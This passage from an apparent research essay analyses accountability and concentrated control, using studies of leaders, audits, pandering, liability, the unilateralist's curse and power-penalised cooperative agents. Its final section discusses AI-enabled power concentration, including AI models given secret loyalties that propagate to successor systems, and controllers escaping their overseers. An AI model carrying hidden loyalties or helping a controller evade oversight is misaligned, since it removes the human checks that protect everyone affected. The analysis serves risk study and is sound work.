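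Berry and Fowler also argue that Jones and Olken's method could mistake the disruption of a sudden death for the influence of the person who died. If every unexpected transition harms the economy for a while, growth will change after a death even if all leaders are identical. Jones and Olken had partly answered this by leaving out the first year or two after each death, which made little difference to the results for autocrats. Growth also rose slightly on average after autocrats died, whereas disruption should have lowered it. Berry and Fowler's method doesn't have this weakness, because disruption makes it less likely to find an effect. It could find effects that aren't there if results determined how long leaders stayed in office, but this rarely happened in simulations with realistic turnover. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, found that the method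 also performs well on simulated data resembling the long records of pre-modern rulers.

Berry and Fowler examined nine outcomes for major American companies and found that chief executives had a significant effect on only one, how much cash the company held. With nine tests, one such result could easily be a false alarm. The apparent conflict with the Danish hospital study may arise because that study compared having a chief executive with not having one, while Berry and Fowler compared one chief executive with another. Companies might suffer whenever the chief executive is away and still do equally well under any of the people they would consider hiring. Silencing an AI agent differs from replacing it with another model in the same way. The companies also differ in size. The Danish ones were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school.

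Even where leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which of them were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each of 650 national leaders, all in office for at least three years, contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish only about 45 of the contributions from zero. The largest positive one belonged to Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. The most significant negative one belonged to Raoul Cédras, a general whose overthrow of Haiti's elected president led to crippling foreign sanctions.

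Average growth during a leader's time in office was almost useless for judging that leader. In simulations, it gave worse estimates than assuming that every leader had the same effect. Easterly and Pennings's method divides the gap between a leader's record and the typical one by about six, so a leader whose country grew three percentage points faster than expected would get credit for about half a point. Autocrats varied more in quality than democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies was also more erratic, so autocrats were no more likely to have effects that could be distinguished from noise.

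After these challenges, the evidence still shows that national leaders affect growth, most clearly where few institutions constrain them. It doesn't show that any leader came close to decisive control over an economy. It also shows that a forum that judges a leader by results will often reward luck, which makes accountability difficult. Many voters have to judge a president after a single four-year term. Football coaches have a much simpler job, and their teams play many games a season, yet Berry and Fowler could not show from any professional coach's first four seasons that he was better than average.

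### Mayors who can and cannot be re-elected

It is easier to attribute theft to one person than growth. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities, chosen by public lottery, had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the reports on 476 municipalities in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors could stand for re-election. Ferraz and Finan found that these mayors misappropriated 27 percent less than mayors in their second term.

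The simple model of dismissal predicts this kind of difference, since the threat of losing a job doesn't deter someone whose job is about to end anyway. But second-term mayors have also won two elections and had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with first-term mayors who had previous political experience. They also compared mayors who had narrowly won a second term with newcomers who had narrowly beaten an incumbent. The difference remained in each comparison.

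The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that elections partly substitute for weak courts. If a second-term mayor would steal 100,000 reais, the prospect of another election would reduce that to about 73,000, so most of the theft would remain.

Evidence from the United States is similar. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) used changes in state term limits to compare governors who had the same experience but differed in whether they could stand again. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could stand again. Experience also helped. Among governors who could not stand again, those who had already won re-election did better than those in their first term. Term limits can therefore force out competent governors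 as well as remove accountability in their last term.

Voters can only punish what they know about. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audit reports came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose reports came out afterwards. Reports of corruption reduced a mayor's chance of re-election, and did so more where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. This result has not generalised well. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated randomised trials in several countries, in which researchers gave voters information about politicians' performance. The combined results, published in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), showed no overall effect on how people voted or whether they voted. Voters may respond less to a leaflet from someone they don't know than to a scandal reported on the radio.

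### Audits

Benjamin Olken tested audits directly in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages before construction that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

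To measure theft, engineers dug up samples of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. Olken's team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. The missing share of spending was 27.7 percent in villages that expected the ordinary chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit for certain.

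The 8-point reduction is strong evidence that accountability can change behaviour, because Olken assigned the audits at random and measured the roads himself. But a lot of money still disappeared in villages that knew auditors were coming. Even a certain audit doesn't guarantee punishment, since auditors mostly check paperwork and may find no proof of a crime. Some project leaders in the audited villages also changed how they benefited, giving more of the jobs to their relatives, which was harder to punish than stealing gravel.

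Olken also tried accountability to the villagers. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders had to explain their spending, and added anonymous comment forms in some of these villages. More people came and more of them spoke, but missing spending fell very little on average. Villagers noticed when somebody had stolen their wages, and that kind of theft did fall. Missing materials cost each villager too little to justify confronting the village head.

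Later studies in Brazil had similar results. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig (2018) report an experiment in which the federal government raised some municipalities' annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchases with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points, but the quality of health services did not improve. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time, and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. They attribute most of the reduction to the legal and other consequences of getting caught, and less to the fear of losing elections.

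### Power and accountability in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can give people power and accountability separately. Much of this work concerns moral hazard, in which one person makes a decision and somebody else bears most of the risk. An investment manager who earns commission on a client's gains, for instance, bears none of the client's losses.

Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau (2013), in *Masters of the Universe*, found that people who felt powerful, or who held formal authority, made more selfish decisions in such situations. According to *Perilous and Unaccountable*, by Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, the 2013 study also found that accountability reduced this selfishness when people had to justify how they reached a decision, rather than only its outcome. Consistent with this, Diana Rus, Daan van Knippenberg and Barbara Wisse (2012) reported in *Leader Power and Self-Serving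 Behavior* that powerful leaders served themselves less if they expected to account for their actions.

Power affects people differently. Brady and colleagues compared two ways of gaining rank in a group, by intimidating others (dominance) and by having skills that others respect (prestige). Across 13 studies with 26,880 observations, eight of them preregistered, more dominant decision-makers were more willing to take gambles whose losses fell on others, partly because they paid more attention to getting results than to how they got them.

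They also preferred to be judged on their results. If this holds outside the laboratory, the people most likely to gamble with others' welfare will tend to ask for the form of accountability that restrains them less. A controlling agent that can choose how its forum evaluates it may do the same.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviews the wider literature on judgement. It defines accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. This definition is looser than Bovens's because it doesn't require a real forum or real consequences. It suits experiments in which a researcher tells students they will have to explain their answers afterwards.

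Their main conclusion was that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did.

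More careful thought doesn't always produce better judgement. People often give weight to irrelevant details when they predict how somebody will behave. In some experiments, accountable people did this more because they tried harder to use everything they had read.

### Pandering to the forum

A forum that knows less than the agent can make the agent's decisions worse. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) modelled this in *The Politician and the Judge*. Their model applies to the dam board if A decides about the gate for one term, and B and C then decide whether to keep her for a second and final term.

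Suppose B and C believe that the gate should stay shut this term, and beliefs like theirs are right 60 percent of the time. A knows which position is right. She has an 80 percent chance of sharing B and C's goals, and otherwise she prefers whatever is wrong for them. B and C will vote on whether to keep her without knowing whether her decision was right.

| A's situation | Right in first term | Right in second term | Average |
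|---|---|---|---|
| Her job is secure | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B and C can dismiss her, and she cares most about the job | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| B and C can dismiss her, and she cares most about the gate | 80% | 83% | 82% |

If A cares most about keeping her job, she shuts the gate whatever she knows, because B and C expect a trustworthy person to shut it. She would do the same if her goals were bad, so B and C learn nothing about her. Accountability therefore makes the first term worse without improving the second. If A cares more about the gate than about her job, she follows her own judgement, and B and C keep her only if she shuts the gate. They then remove her somewhat more often if her goals are bad than if they are good, which slightly improves the second term.

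The result changes if there is only a 50 percent chance that A shares B and C's goals. A secure A is then right half the time. An A who panders is right 60 percent of the time in the first term and 50 percent in the second, or 55 percent on average. But B and C could do better still by deciding about the gate themselves, because they would be right 60 percent of the time in both terms. Maskin and Tirole concluded that officials should have secure positions, as many judges do, when the public knows little about the decision and is slow to learn how it turned out.

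*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts 2001) models when a leader will pander by choosing a popular policy she believes is wrong. Voters in the model want to keep a competent leader but can't observe competence directly. If they will probably learn before the next election whether a policy worked, the leader does better to choose the policy she believes in, even if it is unpopular. If they probably won't, she may pander. She has less reason to pander when she is far ahead of her challenger or far behind, because one decision is then unlikely to change the result. A weak leader who is behind may even choose an unpopular policy she believes is wrong, because it makes her look as if she knows something voters don't.

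American trial judges seem to respond to such pressures. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where judges must periodically ask voters to keep them in office, and found that judges gave longer sentences as these votes approached (*Accountability and Coercion*, 2004). They attributed at least 1,818 years of imprisonment to this effect. They argue that voters are more likely to hear about a criminal who got off lightly than about one whose sentence was too long. It is hard to see why the right sentence for a burglary should depend on the date of the next election, though someone who thinks sentences are normally too short could regard the change as an improvement.

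### Judging results or judging reasons

Accountability for results can also make people persist with mistakes, because a person who will be held responsible for a loss has a reason to risk more to recover it. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied people who had chosen to fund one product over another and then learned that their choice was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome.

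*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), describes a larger and longer experiment that qualifies this. More than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament were randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good reasoning practices, and the gap grew over time, but those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

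The forecasters answered many questions and soon found out whether they were right, so luck mattered less and they could learn from mistakes. National leaders get far fewer clear results, as Easterly and Pennings's findings show, so their forums have more reason to examine how they reached their decisions. To do so, a forum must understand the decision and be able to see what the leader knew. Guidelines for good reasoning may also become rules to follow for their own sake.

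### Powerful agents and weak forums

None of these studies measured whether accountability prevents rare disasters. Researchers could detect changes in growth and theft because they could measure growth in every country each year and the amount of gravel in every road. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars after leaders died and found none, but they warn that wars may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. Even if a ruler has great influence over whether a war starts, a sample of 57 deaths could be too small to show it.

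The forums in the accountability studies were also stronger than the people they judged, or at least beyond their control. Brazilian mayors couldn't abolish the federal audit lottery, and Indonesian village heads couldn't dismiss the national government's auditors. Participants in laboratory experiments couldn't cancel the interview where they would have to justify themselves. The studies therefore show what accountability can do when the controlling agent can't block its consequences. An agent that controls its own removal doesn't meet that condition.

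Peru in the 1990s formally had courts, elections and a free press, but its secret police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed many of the people who were supposed to check the government. He kept signed receipts and filmed the payments, and John McMillan and Pablo Zoido analysed these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004). A television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician, which suggests that Montesinos feared publicity most. In September 2000, Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bribed, broadcast one of his videos, which showed him bribing a member of congress, and the government fell within months.

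## Whether an accountable controller lowers the risk of catastrophe

Nobody has measured whether accountability prevents rare disasters, so the claim that it does rests on an argument, which is stronger for some kinds of failure than for others. If A alone decides when the dam gate opens, there are four dangers.

- Deliberate misuse: A floods the valley because she expects to gain from it, perhaps by buying the ruined land cheaply.
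- Uncorrected error: A misreads the river and nobody can overrule her.
- Capture: somebody bribes, threatens or deceives A, and so controls the gate through her.
- Entrenchment: A makes herself impossible to remove. This floods nothing by itself, but it makes the other dangers last longer.

### Why one controller is a gamble

Concentrated control can be dangerous even if it produces equally good decisions on average. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, modelled organisations whose managers differ in how well they choose other managers. A good manager appoints another good one with probability q₁, and a bad manager does so with a lower probability, q₂. In the long run, the share of managers who are good is

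q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂),

whether one boss makes all the appointments or each manager makes one. If q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.4, two thirds of managers are good either way.

Managers are more often all good or all bad together when one of them appoints everyone's successor. Suppose ten managers each appoint their own successor. All ten are good 1.7 percent of the time, and all ten are bad 0.002 percent of the time. If one of the ten is a boss who appoints everyone's successor, including her own, those figures rise to 7.2 percent and 0.2 percent. Having a boss therefore makes it about 120 times as likely that all ten are bad, although the managers' average quality is the same.

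More variation helps if good managers make each other much more productive, but it hurts if the first few good managers matter most. They probably do at a dam, where one competent person may be enough to notice a mistake.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) applies the same reasoning to governments. A saver who divides her money among many investment managers can expect the same average return as one who gives it all to a single manager, but with smaller swings. Large swings do lasting damage if there is a threshold below which recovery is difficult. In Sah's example, a country loses its credit rating, shelves its projects and pays more to borrow for years. One bad dictator can push a country below such a threshold, even if centralised decisions are otherwise more efficient.

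### The argument for accountability

If somebody must have control, accountability might make the gamble safer. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A forum selects better controllers than would otherwise take charge.
2. The prospect of consequences deters misuse.
3. Having to explain decisions exposes errors while somebody can still correct them.
4. The forum can remove a controller who turns out to be bad.
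5. Therefore, an accountable controller is less likely to cause a catastrophe than an unaccountable one.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the forum doesn't create dangers as large as those it removes. Even if all the premises are true, each supports the conclusion more strongly for some dangers than for others.

| | Misuse | Error | Capture | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
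| Selection | Can keep out people with a record of selfishness | Can favour competence | Can favour people who are hard to bribe | Stops working if the controller chooses her successor |
| Deterrence | Works if the penalty outweighs the gain | Encourages care, but nobody intends an error | May not reach whoever is behind the controller | Fails if the controller expects to escape every penalty |
| Exposure | Makes detection likelier | Helps most here, if there is time | Can reveal a bribe or a threat | Can give early warning |
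| Removal | Prevents a repeat | Prevents a repeat | Fails if the captor can also control the successor | Works only before entrenchment is complete |

### Selecting a better controller

Sah describes an old argument for centralisation, that a society will choose its rulers more carefully if it has fewer of them. Chinese emperors, for example, sometimes personally supervised the examinations for officials. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the tests through coaching, and that tests change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. Nobody can fully foresee those abilities, so a larger and more varied group of decision-makers provides some insurance.

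A forum that appoints controllers has to do better than the process it replaces. In the example above, if each boss chose her own successor, two thirds of bosses would be good in the long run, so a forum would raise that share only if it chose good controllers more often than that. But even a forum with the same average success rate could make it less likely that one bad boss follows another. This happens 60 percent of the time when a bad boss chooses her own successor, but would happen only a third of the time if the forum made each choice independently of who the previous boss was.

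The forum can learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from the absence of past ones. Suppose A is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years without one, the chance that she is dangerous is still 40 percent. The forum could learn more from near misses.

### Deterring a harm that nobody can punish

If a catastrophe destroys the forum, the forum can't punish A for it. The threat of dismissal deters A only in proportion to the chance that somebody will carry it out. If the flood would drown B and C, and nobody else can punish her, that chance is zero. If the flood would also drown A, she already has a strong selfish reason to avoid it. The remaining danger is mostly that she will make an error, such as failing to notice a broken gauge, which a threat can't make her notice.

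Even when the forum would survive, a controller may not expect to still be in the job when a disaster happens. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) quotes John Downer's observation that managers usually hold their positions for only a few years, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 99.6 percent chance of leaving before one happens.

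The best reply is to judge conduct before any harm occurs. B and C could dismiss A for switching off an alarm or opening the gate without checking the valley, even if nobody got hurt. An insurer could raise her premium for the same reasons, which would make her pay now for part of a future accident. Both methods require somebody to know which actions lead to disaster.

### Penalties smaller than the harm

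Another objection is that A can't lose more than she has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) considers someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, a utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

Suppose an alarm costing £1 million would reduce the annual risk of a £1 billion flood from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent £10 million in expected damage, so the valley's residents should want it. But if A has only £60 million and must pay for any flood she causes, the alarm would reduce her expected payments by just £600,000, which is less than it costs, so she won't buy it.

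The result changes if A is liable only when she fails to take proper care, which here means buying the alarm. Without it, she can expect to lose £1.2 million, or 2 percent of her £60 million, so she does better to buy it for £1 million and have no further liability. Shavell shows that this rule, which lawyers call negligence, generally makes people take proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. A forum that judges A's conduct can therefore sometimes make her take precautions that a forum judging only the result could not. But a careful A no longer pays for the floods she causes, so she may run a dam that isn't worth the remaining risk.

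Shavell considers several other remedies.

- Compulsory insurance makes A pay the expected cost of floods through her premiums. But if the insurer can't see how careful she is, full coverage leaves her with no financial reason to take care.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out people who couldn't pay for an accident. It also excludes some who could easily pay the expected cost, such as the owner of a chemical plant that could cause millions in damage but probably won't.
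- Extending liability to an employer or parent company helps if that party has more money and can influence what A does.
- Safety rules and prison don't depend on A's wealth. However, rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and prison is costly to impose.

There may not be enough money to pay for a very large disaster. Trout estimates that no company can insure itself for more than about $20 billion. On their mid-2025 finances, the largest technology companies could pay that much, but many AI start-ups probably could not. Existing insurance policies also exclude many of the worst cases, such as failures of critical infrastructure, leaving the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Trout's earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments act as insurers of last resort and charge according to risk, though it notes that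 governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, if a £10 million accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a £100 billion disaster, a court might add £100 million in punitive damages. Trout objects that this would stretch existing law, that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and that companies would receive a noisy signal about what to change. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for disasters that come without warning.

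The judgment-proof problem is less serious for deliberate misuse than for carelessness. To stop A from flooding the valley for profit, the expected penalty only needs to exceed her profit. If she would make £10 million, a guaranteed fine of £50 million is enough, even though the flood would do £1 billion of damage. But the cap matters again if the gain is enormous, as it might be for someone trying to seize control of a country.

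### Exposing errors in time

Accountability seems most promising against errors, because a well-meaning controller should want to know about them. Suppose A explains her plan each afternoon and opens the gate each evening. If B and C spot half of her catastrophic mistakes and A listens, they halve the risk from error. If she explains her decision only the next morning, B and C are too late to prevent the first flood, though they can still prevent a second.

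The forum must also see something A has missed. If all three rely on the same broken gauge, B and C will approve her worst decisions. They may even make matters worse if A starts to pander to them.

Suppose A listens to the objections but isn't convinced. If B and C can stop her, some of the benefit comes from their veto. Otherwise, they have to rely on her changing her mind. Accountability therefore works best against error when the controller is either willing to listen or no longer fully in control.

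### Removing the wrong controller

The power to remove A helps only if the forum can distinguish good controllers from bad ones. Suppose half of all candidates have a 4 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe and the other half have none. If a lottery appoints one candidate for 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 44 percent. If a new lottery appoints somebody every year, the chance rises to about 64 percent, because bad controllers will almost certainly hold power in several of those years. Replacing controllers at random is therefore worse than keeping one whose quality nobody knows.

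A forum with some judgement can do better. If it dismisses bad controllers with probability d each year and good ones with probability g, and half of all replacements are bad, then in the long run a bad controller is in charge for a fraction g / (d + g) of the time. With d at 20 percent and g at 5 percent, this is a fifth of the time, compared with half when d and g are equal. Raising both probabilities by the same factor doesn't lower the fraction, because it depends only on the ratio of d to g.

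The threat of removal also gives outsiders a way to control A. Suppose B and C each have an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If either can dismiss A alone, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is corrupt and can coerce her by threatening dismissal. Requiring both votes reduces this chance to 1 percent, but gives a bad A a 19 percent chance of finding someone corrupt to block her dismissal. Requiring B and C to justify a dismissal in public, or before a court, would make both kinds of corruption harder, but would also slow the removal of a dangerous controller.

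Accountability can also disappear over time if A uses her control to weaken the forum. Suppose accountability halves her annual risk of causing a catastrophe, from 2 percent to 1 percent, but each year she has a chance of escaping it permanently. If she never escapes, the risk over 50 years is 39 percent, compared with 64 percent for a controller who was never accountable. A 1 percent annual chance of escape raises the 50-year risk to 45 percent. A 5 percent chance raises it to about 56 percent, which removes two thirds of the benefit.

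One answer is to ensure, before the controller takes charge, that she cannot change the forum's budget, membership or powers. This is easier while influence is still spread out, because a controller who can already change them has little reason to give up that power. Fixed terms help for the same reason, provided that soldiers and officials will enforce them.

### People the forum leaves out

A forum can also make a catastrophe more likely by holding A to the wrong standard. Suppose B and C live upstream, and opening the gate would save them £5 million but cause £50 million in damage downstream. If A answers only to B and C, they may dismiss her for keeping the gate shut. If A cared about everyone in the valley, the valley would be safer if she did not answer to this forum.

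Such a forum still helps when its members share the danger. Neither the upstream nor the downstream farmers want the dam to collapse, so B and C have good reason to ask whether A has inspected it. The problem arises when harm falls on people outside the forum, including those not yet born, who can't join one.

A controller could be made accountable to everyone its decisions affect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) discusses a similar question about who should vote on a risky initiative. If two of the three agents who could carry it out are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are against, it may seem wrong to count only the three. Some people may have decided not to acquire the ability to act because they thought the project was a bad idea, so excluding those who can't act may also bias the vote. However,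 a small group is easier to identify and assemble, and a larger one may know less about the subject.

### Accountability compared with dispersal

Instead of making one controller more accountable, people could divide control among several. A simple calculation shows how much the method of division matters. If the chance of a catastrophic decision is p each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

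1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

Suppose a single controller has a 2 percent chance of making such a decision each year, and accountability halves that chance. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Risk each year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 2% | 64% |
| One accountable controller | 1% | 39% |
| Two independent controllers who must both agree | 0.04% | 2% |
| Two controllers who must both agree, with a quarter of failures shared | 0.52% | 23% |
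| Two independent controllers who can each act alone | 3.96% | 87% |

It may be optimistic to assume that accountability halves the risk. Making audits certain reduced missing money in Indonesian villages by about 30 percent, and a similar reduction in catastrophic decisions would leave the 50-year risk at 51 percent. Accountability would have to prevent 98 percent of catastrophic decisions to be as safe as requiring two independent controllers to agree.

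But real controllers are rarely independent. They may read the same gauge, believe the same adviser or take money from the same person. In the fourth row, shared failures occur in 0.5 percent of years and separate failures coincide in about 0.02 percent more, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. The joint arrangement is still safer than halving one controller's risk unless the two controllers share about half or more of their failures. Sah and Stiglitz's model suggests that having different people appoint the two controllers could reduce this overlap.

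People can also combine the two remedies. If two controllers must both agree, they share a quarter of their failures, and accountability halves each one's risk, the 50-year risk falls from 23 percent to 12 percent.

Requiring agreement increases the risk of catastrophe when inaction is the danger. If the reservoir is about to burst and the gate must open, either controller can cause a catastrophe by refusing. If there is one such emergency every year, and each controller wrongly refuses with probability 2 percent, the risk over 50 years is 87 percent. The safer arrangement therefore depends on whether opening the gate or leaving it shut is more likely to be disastrous.

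Sah and Stiglitz compared requiring two managers to approve a project with letting either manager approve it. They considered ordinary investments, half of which earn a certain sum while the other half lose the same amount. If all managers accept the same fraction of projects, requiring two approvals is better when that fraction is above half, and letting either manager approve is better when it is below half. The harm from a catastrophe is far greater than the benefit of a good decision, which strengthens the case for two approvals, except when delay could itself be catastrophic.

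### The unilateralist's curse

The last row of the table is an example of what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If N agents can each carry out a harmful initiative, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A harmful initiative can go ahead even if nobody has bad motives. In one calculation by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent estimates the value of an initiative whose true value is −1, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakes it for a good idea about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one does. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier, and one person who thought it would do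 little harm was enough.

Dispersing control in this way is therefore worse than concentrating it. If accountability halves the risk from each of two agents who can act alone, the 50-year risk falls from 87 percent to 63 percent, about the same as for one unaccountable controller. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group could avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting its tallest member decide. This removes the bias toward action but exposes the group to that person's mistakes. A majority vote also removes the bias and depends less on one person's judgement.

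If agents can't hold a vote, each can instead ask what it would mean if she were the only one who wanted to act, and so demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one model, a lone agent does best to act whenever her estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, the threshold rises to about half the standard deviation of their errors, and with four, to the full standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly considers agents who learn from what the others have done. If nobody else has opened the gate, A might suspect that they know something she doesn't.

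Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support so much caution, because mavericks and dissidents have often brought progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that unilateral action may have been useful mainly because past societies discouraged it too strongly. History is also weak evidence about the worst cases, since nobody would be alive to record an initiative that killed everyone.

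### Training agents to limit each other's power

A further option is to reduce how much damage one agent can do, without giving anyone a veto. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated agents. They defined one agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first did the most harmful thing it could for a single step and then returned to normal. They trained each agent to maximize

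task reward − λ × others' power over it,

where λ sets how much reward the agent should give up for safety.

In one of their games, an agent can choose an action worth 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, or an action worth 2 that nobody can affect. The risky action scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent chooses the safe one when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained two agents to make soup in a simulated kitchen. Each had a private pot, and both could reach a closer, shared one. Using the shared pot saved time but let either cook ruin the other's soup with a wrong ingredient. The researchers tried two training methods. The first occasionally replaced the other cook's action with a harmful one, and the second subtracted a penalty for power at every step.

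| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional harmful actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

Both methods reduced the cooks' reward by about 10 percent and greatly limited the harm one faulty cook could do to the other. In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The power penalty again lowered the reward by about 10 percent, and it cut each cook's average power from more than 100,000 to less than 140. That loss of reward would be worthwhile if the power penalty prevented an explosion in roughly one game in 10,000.

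Training with occasional harmful actions failed to control the danger in this version. Li and Dennis set the chance of a harmful action at 1 in 10,000 per step, so the agents saw too few examples to learn from. Forums that wait for disasters before judging controllers face a similar problem.

This method limits the damage whether the other agent is malfunctioning, under attack or pursuing new goals. These cases correspond roughly to error, capture and misuse. Li and Dennis also explain why agents should keep limiting each other's power after something goes wrong. If the agents did this only at the start, one failure would make them return to an efficient assembly line that any member could stop, just when they had evidence that a member was unreliable.

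The results come from small simulations with five trials for most methods, and the kitchen had only two cooks, who wanted the same thing. The definition of power covers a single harmful step, but a real saboteur could plan several. The step-by-step penalty also required resetting the simulator to see what would have happened if the other cook had acted differently, which is impossible with a real dam.

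## Companies, states and AI systems as controlling agents

A leader usually needs many people to carry out a plan, and those people can refuse, leak it or leave. AI could remove this limit, which is the main reason to think the tendency claim might be true of AI companies and the states that regulate them.

### Work without cooperation

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, said in a later interview with the organisation that launching a coup or invading a country also takes many willing people, which limits how extreme such projects can be. She expects this limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work and follow the instructions of whoever runs them.

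At the dam, the gatekeeper can refuse orders. If A replaced the gatekeeper with a motor that always carries them out, A would gain decisive control without any change to the rules about who may give orders.

A large staff also makes it harder to keep a bad plan secret. If each person who sees the plan has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent with 200 people and 5 percent with five. Colleagues often share loyalties and fears, so 200 real people offer less protection than this. Even so, a small group is easier to bribe or threaten.

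Someone might build a secret loyalty into an AI model, so that it seems to behave normally but serves one person's interests. 80,000 Hours worries that such a model could help train its successors and pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies rely on systems that all serve the same person. A head of state might not need secrecy if the armed forces openly trained their systems to obey the president instead of the law. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders have always depended on a ruling coalition, such as generals and intelligence chiefs in a state or directors and senior executives in a company. Loyal AI systems could make that coalition unnecessary.

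But dependence on other people doesn't always restrain a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees' threat protected him from the board that was supposed to judge him. In an automated company, the result of such a dispute might depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed.

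A company could lose its human checks without anyone seeking power. Engineers are expensive, AI systems may do the same work more cheaply, and human reviewers may slow that work down. A company that kept its reviewers for oversight could fall behind competitors that removed theirs.

### Whether one organisation would pull ahead

Replacing employees with AI systems concentrates influence inside an organisation. Influence over the wider world would concentrate in one organisation only if its lead over the others also grew. That could happen if AI systems learn to do AI research, because the first company to automate its research could use each improved system to build the next one faster. Competitors that started a few months later might never catch up.

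Even a company that grows much faster than the rest of the economy can take decades to dominate it. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. If one did, and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would account for half of world output after about 20 years and 99 percent after about 40. If it tripled in size every year, it would reach those shares after about four and nine years. So if automated research greatly speeds up a company's growth, rivals and governments would have much less time to respond than if it helps only a little.

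80,000 Hours lists obstacles that might keep power spread out, which makes its version of the tendency claim easier to test than most.

- AI may turn out to be less capable than people expect, or automated research may speed up progress only slightly.
- Competition may give many companies and consumers access to similar systems.
- Regulators may redistribute the gains, and people who are powerful now will resist losing their positions.
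- Someone who wants to seize power may hesitate to use an AI system that could turn on him.

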